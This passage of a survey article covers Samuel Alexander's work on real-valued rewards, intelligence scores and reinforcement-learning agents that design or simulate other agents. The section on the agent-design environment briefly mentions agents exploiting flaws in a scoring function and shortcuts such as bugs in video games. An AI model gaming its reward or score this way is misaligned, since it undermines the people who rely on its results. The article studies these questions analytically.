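| Formal Laurent series | Powers of an infinitely small quantity ε, as in 5ε⁻¹ + 2ε³, where ε⁻¹ is infinitely large | Fairly practical for simple tasks, such as those that need an infinite penalty for a patient's death, but probably not enough for AGI |
| Hyperreal numbers | A much richer supply of infinite and infinitely small numbers, which depends on a free ultrafilter | Possibly useful for proving theorems about AGI, but probably never as actual rewards |
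| Surreal numbers | All the numbers above and more, in stages that correspond to ordinals | The most promising for AGI, but hardly practical |

Laurent series fail for much the same reason as real numbers. Some orderings have items that lie above an endless sequence of ordinary steps, and further items that lie above an endless sequence of these bigger jumps. The strength of mathematical theories is ordered this way. In Laurent series, each bigger jump moves to a lower power of ε, so an endless sequence of jumps eventually passes every item. With surreal rewards, an agent could presumably understand only environments whose rewards are built at stages numbered by ordinals it understands. Alexander counts this in favor of his ordinal measure of intelligence.

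### Order, gaps and training

Premise 2 depends on the fixed gap. Real numbers can preserve the order of any countable ranking, because one can place the items one at a time and there is always room between two neighbors. For example, giving nᵏ the value 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and 2ⁿ the value 1 preserves their order, but the values of n²⁰ and n²¹ then differ by less than a millionth. Alexander acknowledges this and warns that tiny measurement errors would eventually matter more than the real differences. Small gaps also affect how an agent weighs risks, since it would give up very little for a chance at the top item. But the ordering alone does not determine how much the agent should give up, so calling the rewards misleading requires a further judgment about values.

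The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is weaker. An agent may be able to attempt a task even if its training rewards never measured that task. In the two-button environment, a designer could give a reward of 1 for blue and 0 for red, and the agent would learn to press blue forever. Alexander's objection to building in the right actions applies here too, and it is strong when nobody knows what the right actions are. But designers can often check a result without knowing how to get it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned through RL with numerical rewards to write proofs that a computer can check, and it solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. That doesn't make it an AGI, and it wasn't asked to produce ever stronger theories, but real-valued rewards were enough to train a skill that Alexander's mathematical task requires.

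Preference-based learning also doesn't always avoid the limits of real-valued rewards. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences often fit a real-valued reward to people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to maximize it. If the preferences are non-Archimedean, the fitted reward has the same limits. Only methods that never convert the comparisons into real numbers avoid these limits.

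### When one number can express a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the question from the theory of rational choice. The AI researcher Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward which depends only on the latest step, combined with a suitable discount, can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

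- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
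- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

Abel and colleagues had already proved, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks. One such task is to choose different actions in two situations, when it doesn't matter which action goes with which. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the condition about time.

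Alexander's medical example violates continuity. Suppose a cure is worth 1, no treatment 0 and death −1,000,000. An agent that maximizes expected reward will gamble on the cure if the risk of death is below about one in a million. If death is infinitely bad, the agent will refuse the gamble however small the risk. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that such an outcome requires a reward with two components when the other outcomes meet the usual conditions. The agent compares the first component, safety, and uses the second only to break ties, much as one compares Laurent series with two terms. This supports Alexander's claim that a single real number cannot express every goal. Whether people have such goals in medicine is less clear, since a surgeon who accepted no risk of death for any lesser benefit could never operate just to relieve pain.

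*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that scalar rewards cannot express goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on a common scale, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem by Bowling and colleagues, but treats what a reward can express as only one of several questions about how to write down a goal. All this work concerns which goals a reward can represent, and does not prove that an agent trained on real-valued rewards cannot become generally intelligent.

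### The Garden of Eden paradox

In their 2024 paper, Alexander and Pedersen keep ordinary rewards and question whether real numbers are fine-grained enough for intelligence scores. Their Garden of Eden environment gives a reward of 1 at the start, −1 the first time the agent performs a forbidden action, and 0 otherwise. One agent has a 1% chance of performing the forbidden action on each turn, and another has a 99% chance. An agent's expected total reward after n turns is the probability that it has not yet performed the forbidden action, which is 0.99ⁿ for the first agent and 0.01ⁿ for the second.

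| Turns | 1% agent | 99% agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | about 0.904 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 100 | about 0.366 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| In the limit | 0 | 0 |

Alexander and Pedersen turn this into a paradox about intelligence by constructing a UTM that is symmetric except for the Garden, which has a 1-bit program, and its dual, which needs 2 bits. Both agents ignore rewards, so they are self-dual and their results in all other environments cancel out. Each agent's score is therefore (1/2 − 1/4) times its expected total reward in the Garden. Both agents score 0, while an agent that never sins scores 1/4. Alexander and Pedersen compare the problem to measuring length, where a set of two points is larger than a set of one point but both have length 0.

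They solve this by making the score a hyperreal number, which can be represented by an infinite list of real numbers. A free ultrafilter determines which sets of positions count as majorities, and one list is larger than another if its entries are larger at a majority of positions. Alexander remarks that he had essentially reinvented this construction in his 2019 election without noticing.

An agent's hyperreal score is the list of its ordinary scores after each number of turns. After n turns, the 1% agent's score is 0.99ⁿ/4 and the 99% agent's is 0.01ⁿ/4. The 1% agent is ahead after every turn, so its hyperreal score is higher. Both hyperreal scores are positive but smaller than any positive real number, because each list eventually falls below any such number and stays there. In general, the hyperreal score differs from the Legg-Hutter score by less than any positive real number. The definition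 requires expected running totals to stay between −1 and 1, as in the theorem about mixing all environments into one.

Alexander and Pedersen reply to several objections. One is that both agents will eventually sin with probability 100%, so the difference between them is irrelevant. They answer that a probability of 100% is not certainty. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 decides each action, and the 1% agent sins if the number is below 0.01, while the 99% agent sins if it is below 0.99. Then the event that the 99% agent never sins lies inside the event that the 1% agent never sins, but not the other way round. The paper prints this inclusion in reverse. They also note that nobody runs an agent forever, and that the 1% agent is clearly better over any finite run.

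A more serious objection is that the UTM is contrived. Alexander and Pedersen conjecture that similar paradoxes arise on more familiar UTMs, but they have no example because the sum behind the score is so hard to calculate. They answer the complaint that nobody can compute with a free ultrafilter by replying that nobody can compute the original measure either. Simulations of the two agents would show the 1% agent ahead, as the hyperreal score does.

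Discounting would remove the paradox without any new kind of number. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one turn earlier, the 1% agent's expected total in the Garden is about 0.92 and the 99% agent's is about 0.10. Alexander and Pedersen accept that one could read the paradox as an argument for discounting, but reply that Legg and Hutter had good reasons to avoid discounting. In 2019 Alexander had objected that discounting involves many arbitrary choices with no known connection to intelligence.

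The choice of a free ultrafilter is also arbitrary, and nobody can write one down the way they can write down a discount rate. In the Garden the choice makes no difference, because the same agent is ahead after every turn. But if one agent were ahead after every even number of turns and another after every odd number, which of them was more intelligent would depend only on the choice of ultrafilter.

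## Agents that design or simulate agents, and the reply to "Reward is Enough"

Alexander's doubts about real numbers concern which goals a reward can express. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four DeepMind researchers, concerns which abilities an agent acquires while it pursues a reward. It proposes that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence all serve the maximization of reward. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected might lead an agent to study the tides, invent tools and found a pebble-collecting company.

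A designer can induce almost any behavior by rewarding exactly that behavior, for example by rewarding every grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that in a rich environment such abilities arise from a reward chosen for some other purpose. One of their main examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. Nobody trained it separately in openings or tactics. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that agents which learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence, though they don't guarantee how much experience this would take.

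### An environment that rewards designing agents

In his 2021 reply, *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander considers the human ability to design RL agents, which the DeepMind paper does not discuss. He calls this ability RL-solving intelligence. An artificial general intelligence should have every intellectual ability that people have, including this one. So if reward is enough for general intelligence, it must also be enough to teach an agent to design agents. By design he means writing the code of a new agent, much as an agent might write a poem. An agent that updates itself during training does not count.

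There are four cases, depending on whether RL can teach this ability and whether people have enough of it themselves:

| | People can design good enough RL agents | People cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **RL can teach agent design** | Strong evidence for the DeepMind conjecture | RL is not a practical path to AGI for people |
| **RL cannot teach it** | RL apparently cannot lead to AGI | RL is not a practical path to AGI for people |

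Alexander assumes from here on that people can design decent agents, which leaves the two cases in the first column. He argues that successes at single tasks will never settle which one holds. Once RL agents can learn chess, they should also be able to design agents that learn chess, then agents that design agents that learn chess, and so on.

One environment might cut this regress short. Alexander calls it M_f, where f is a function that gives every agent a numerical score:

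1. The environment generates a pseudo-random number k.
2. It asks the parent agent to spend exactly k actions, such as keystrokes, on writing a child agent and a proof that the child is an agent.
3. It calculates f for the child, or uses −1 if the parent has not supplied a child and a valid proof.
4. It gives the parent this number as its reward and starts again.

The number k keeps the parent from writing many trivial children. Suppose a child worth 1 takes 10 keystrokes, while better children are worth at most 2 and take at least 100. Without k, the parent could write ten simple children in 100 keystrokes and earn 10, so it would have no reason to write a better one. If the environment requires 100 keystrokes for each child, the parent earns more by writing a child worth 2 than a child worth 1.

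The proof keeps the environment from getting stuck. To score a child, f may have to run it on some tasks, and a program that looks like an agent may loop forever on one of them. There is no general method for deciding whether a given program is a genuine agent, but a computer can check a proof that it is one. However, the parent gets no credit for a good agent if it cannot prove that the program is an agent.

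M_f rewards good design if f is a good measure of agents, but a flaw in f leads it to reward children that exploit the flaw. The Legg-Hutter score is an obvious candidate for f, but no program can compute it. Legg and Veness's approximation is computable, and José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe have proposed other tests. Alexander complains that Silver and colleagues never say how to measure whether an agent is "sufficiently powerful". They do say that a good agent collects a lot of reward in its own environment, but this doesn't give the single score that M_f needs to compare agents across environments.

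Even a perfect f would not guarantee success, because an agent can do well on average and still do badly in M_f, just as a candidate can win an election without winning a particular person's vote. The parent also has to find its first valid answer by luck. In Alexander's imagined run, it types gibberish for many rounds before it submits a child that always takes action 0, with a one-line proof, and earns a reward of 0.000000000013. He suggests running standard RL agents in M_f with some existing measures, but doubts that they would design agents better than themselves.

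Silver and colleagues could object that M_f tests the wrong claim, because it rewards agent design directly, whereas their pebble collector might design agents because that helps it collect pebbles. Alexander answers that nobody could be sure such a task requires agent design, since agents often find shortcuts, such as bugs in video games. That is a good reason to prefer M_f as an experiment. But the DeepMind conjecture is about what happens in practice, so an agent that designed other agents while pursuing a different goal would support it, even if a shortcut existed. Success in M_f would establish only the weaker claim that a reward chosen for agent design can teach agent design.

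### Alexander's answers to objections

Alexander disputes that human evolution is a case in which reward was enough. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, but he replies that evolution selects among random mutations and rewards nobody. There is also no obvious number to use as the reward. A mutation might make animals more fertile but also more sensitive to heat. Its carriers would have more children for many generations, until one heat wave killed them all. An animal's fitness therefore depends on the fitness of its descendants, and he doubts there is one right way to turn this into a reward. His argument undermines the claim that evolution is literally RL, but it is less effective against the claim, which Silver and colleagues also make, that people learn within their lifetimes from something like reward.

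Someone could also cheat by taking the code of an existing agent and rewarding the parent for typing it out. Alexander rejects this because copying doesn't require the ingenuity that design does, just as an environment that rewards one fixed sequence of chess moves doesn't teach chess. He concedes that the example exposes a gap in his question, since he has no formal definition of what it means for an environment to encourage agent design.

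A more elegant idea is to reward each agent for typing its own source code. Alexander tentatively thinks that no environment can do this. Suppose an agent has code c, and the environment tells it to act differently from how an agent with code c would act. The agent cannot obey. If it knew that its code was c and that it was a genuine agent, it could safely run c, see what c would do and do something else. So it cannot know both, much as a knowing agent cannot know both its code and its truthfulness. This does not show that the agent can't type its code, because a program can print its own code without recognizing it. Alexander says the argument needs more work.

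"Reward is Enough" describes agents that must act in real time, for example when facing a lion, and designing other agents may seem too slow and expensive for them. Alexander replies that a general intelligence should be able to do whatever people can do, including what they do on a sabbatical or in a large team with supercomputers. He also refuses to credit RL for indirect help. If RL produced a faster chip and people then used it to build an AGI, he argues, RL would deserve no more credit for the AGI than the inventor of the sail deserves for the discovery of America.

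Alexander notes that skeptics were wrong when they said computers would never master chess or Go, and he offers them "computers will never master designing RL agents" as a position that is easier to defend. He takes no stance on whether it is true. In another version of the reply, he makes the more modest claim that it is not trivial that RL leads to RL-solving intelligence, and that somebody should establish this before calling RL a direct path to AGI.

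In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept reward maximization but argue that a single number cannot capture every trade-off between conflicting goals. Their objection is closer to Alexander's earlier Archimedean trap than to his reply to "Reward is Enough". Using a list of rewards instead of a single number would answer it, but would not settle whether any environment can teach an agent to design agents.

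### AI that helps to design AI

The position Alexander offered skeptics has become hard to defend, because by 2026 language models can write code for a working RL agent on request. But these models learned to program largely from human text, including published RL code, so they do not show that reward alone is enough.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by a Google DeepMind team that included Silver and Singh, comes closer to his test. The team used a neural network as the learning rule for other agents. They ran many agents in many environments and adjusted the network to increase the agents' rewards. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games and outperformed several leading algorithms on tasks that were not used to discover it.

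The children's rewards play the role of f here, and the method does not rely on human text. But people designed the rest of each agent, and no parent writes code and then receives a reward. Instead, the team calculated how small changes to the rule would affect the agents' results and adjusted it accordingly. The work shows that a machine can discover an important part of an RL agent from reward, but not that an RL agent can learn to be the designer.

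AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, does write code. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and an evolutionary search builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used to train Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, so it helped to train its own successors. Its automatic score resembles f, but the result was a faster component instead of a new agent, and the system combines evolutionary search with models trained on human text, so by Alexander's standard the help was indirect.

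### Why a lone parent's child ranks lower

A year before his reply, in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) proved a theorem about machines that create machines. The paper returns to knowing agents and the ordinal levels he had given them. The theorem has demanding assumptions. Parent and child are both truthful and know every logical consequence of what they know. The parent also knows the child's code and that the child is truthful. Alexander takes for granted that a parent who works alone knows the code.

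Under these assumptions the child's level is always lower than the parent's. The parent can use the child's code to write a program P that prints everything the child would list if told to name codes for ordinals forever. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that P prints only genuine codes. This makes P itself a code for exactly the child's level. Since the parent can recognize P as a code, its own level must be higher. The parent never has to run P, so the argument works even if simulating the child would take far too much computation.

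A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps. If the first agent is at level ω+1, its child may be at ω, the first infinite ordinal. The grandchild must then be at some finite level, such as a billion, and at most a billion generations can follow. So there cannot be an endless line of truthful agents in which each one creates the next alone and knows it to be truthful. Alexander named the result after a principle of Charles Darwin and Andrew Knight, which holds that no organism fertilizes itself for an endless series of generations.

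The theorem need not apply to a child with two parents. If each parent writes half of the child's code, keeps that half secret and trusts the other parent, both can trust the child although neither can write P, so the child may rank above both of them. But if a single ancestor created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness, the child must rank below that ancestor. Alexander suggests that researchers who want robust AGIs should build many different ones, while those who worry about losing control might limit the variety.

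The theorem does not rule out an intelligence explosion, in which machines build ever better machines. Alexander points out that a child may be faster than its parent and better at solving practical problems, since the ordinal level measures neither. The assumption about truthfulness also excludes most real cases. Engineers can inspect every number in a neural network without knowing that every statement it outputs is true. And a child that learns from the outside world after its creation can go beyond what its parent could have derived from the child's code.

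### Environments that simulate the agent

In M_f, the environment may run the child to see how good it is. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let an environment run a copy of the agent it is testing. This extended environment can base its rewards on what the agent would do in situations that have not occurred. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many of these environments, because otherwise the rewards will often seem random.

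In one of their examples, the agent sees a button on about a quarter of all turns. It gets 1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing it. When there is no button, its action doesn't affect the reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to determine whether it would push the button if there were one, and gives −1 if it would and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always pushes the button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes it averages 0.5.

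Alexander and colleagues ran four standard RL algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps, repeating each test with five random seeds:

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn |
| --- | --- |
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to push each button would average 0, so all four agents did worse than chance. They learned that pushing brings a reward, which is true on every turn with a button, and nothing they experienced linked this habit to the punishments on the other turns.

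Alexander and colleagues turn such tests into a measure by using the Legg-Hutter formula but summing over extended environments. The new measure can distinguish agents that the old one cannot, such as two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment and differ only in what they would do after an action that neither ever takes. An extended environment can put a copy of each agent in that situation and reward the two agents differently.

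Alexander and colleagues also propose a simple change to an agent, called the reality check. Before each action, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken the actions recorded in its history. If so, it acts as usual. Otherwise it freezes, repeating its first action forever. In a real run the history is always genuine, so only simulated copies can freeze. They prove that the modified agent behaves exactly like the original in every ordinary environment.

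The reality check helps in an environment that rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. On each turn the agent gets 1 if its action matches what it would have done had all earlier rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. An ordinary learner's behavior depends on its rewards, so the history with rewards set to 0 soon contains an action the agent would not have taken. With the reality check, the copy then repeats its first action on every later turn. From that point the environment rewards that action and punishes all others, which a standard agent can easily learn.

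For a harder test, Alexander and colleagues combined this environment with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the agent had two identical joysticks and lost points if it didn't use the one it would have used without any earlier rewards. A second environment rewarded agents for acting as if they learned at half their actual rate. DQN, PPO and their reality-checked versions each played 10,000 episodes of both, and the team repeated the experiment ten times. Graphs of the average reward show that the reality check improved both algorithms significantly in both environments.

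It is less clear that the improved agents are more self-reflective. The reality check makes copies predictable in impossible situations, which makes the environment easier. The check changes nothing in the formal version of the button environment, because the copy's past actions are all genuine and only the latest observation is false. Yet the button environment is where an agent most needs to work out what it would do if there were a button. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that some environments could punish frozen copies, so whether the reality check raises an agent's overall score depends on the choice of UTM.

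### Testing social intelligence with clones

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had pointed out that measures like Legg and Hutter's barely test social intelligence. A social test needs intelligent partners or opponents, and an environment that contains one needs a very long program. Such an environment therefore has a tiny weight in the Legg-Hutter sum, and a test that draws programs at random will almost never produce one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested filling an environment with randomly generated agents, but these would almost never be intelligent unless somebody already knew how to generate intelligent agents.

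In *Extended subdomains*, Alexander argues that the problem affects any benchmark made of simple tests, and he proposes testing an agent against a copy of itself. An extended environment can create the copy, so the environment's program can stay short however complex the agent is. He proves that any procedure for building a test around a given agent can be replaced by a single extended test of about the same complexity. For example, the single test "play this game with a copy of yourself" can replace the tests "play this game with partner A" for every possible A.

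Alexander argues that playing against a clone of oneself can still be social, because an agent's behavior depends on its training and an environment can train the clone differently. In his example, an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a clone that trains twice on every round while the agent trains once. The program takes about 10 to 20 lines, and he expects the two to develop different personalities. He also thinks clones make the test fairer to unfamiliar kinds of minds, since it would be arbitrary to judge a Martian by how well it raises a human baby.

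He calls this a partial solution, and he does not know how to tell which extended environments are social. Clones also make scores hard to compare. In a competitive game, a better learner faces a better opponent, so a brilliant agent may score no higher against its clone than a poor agent does against its own. An agent that cooperates perfectly with copies of itself may still be very bad at dealing with other agents.
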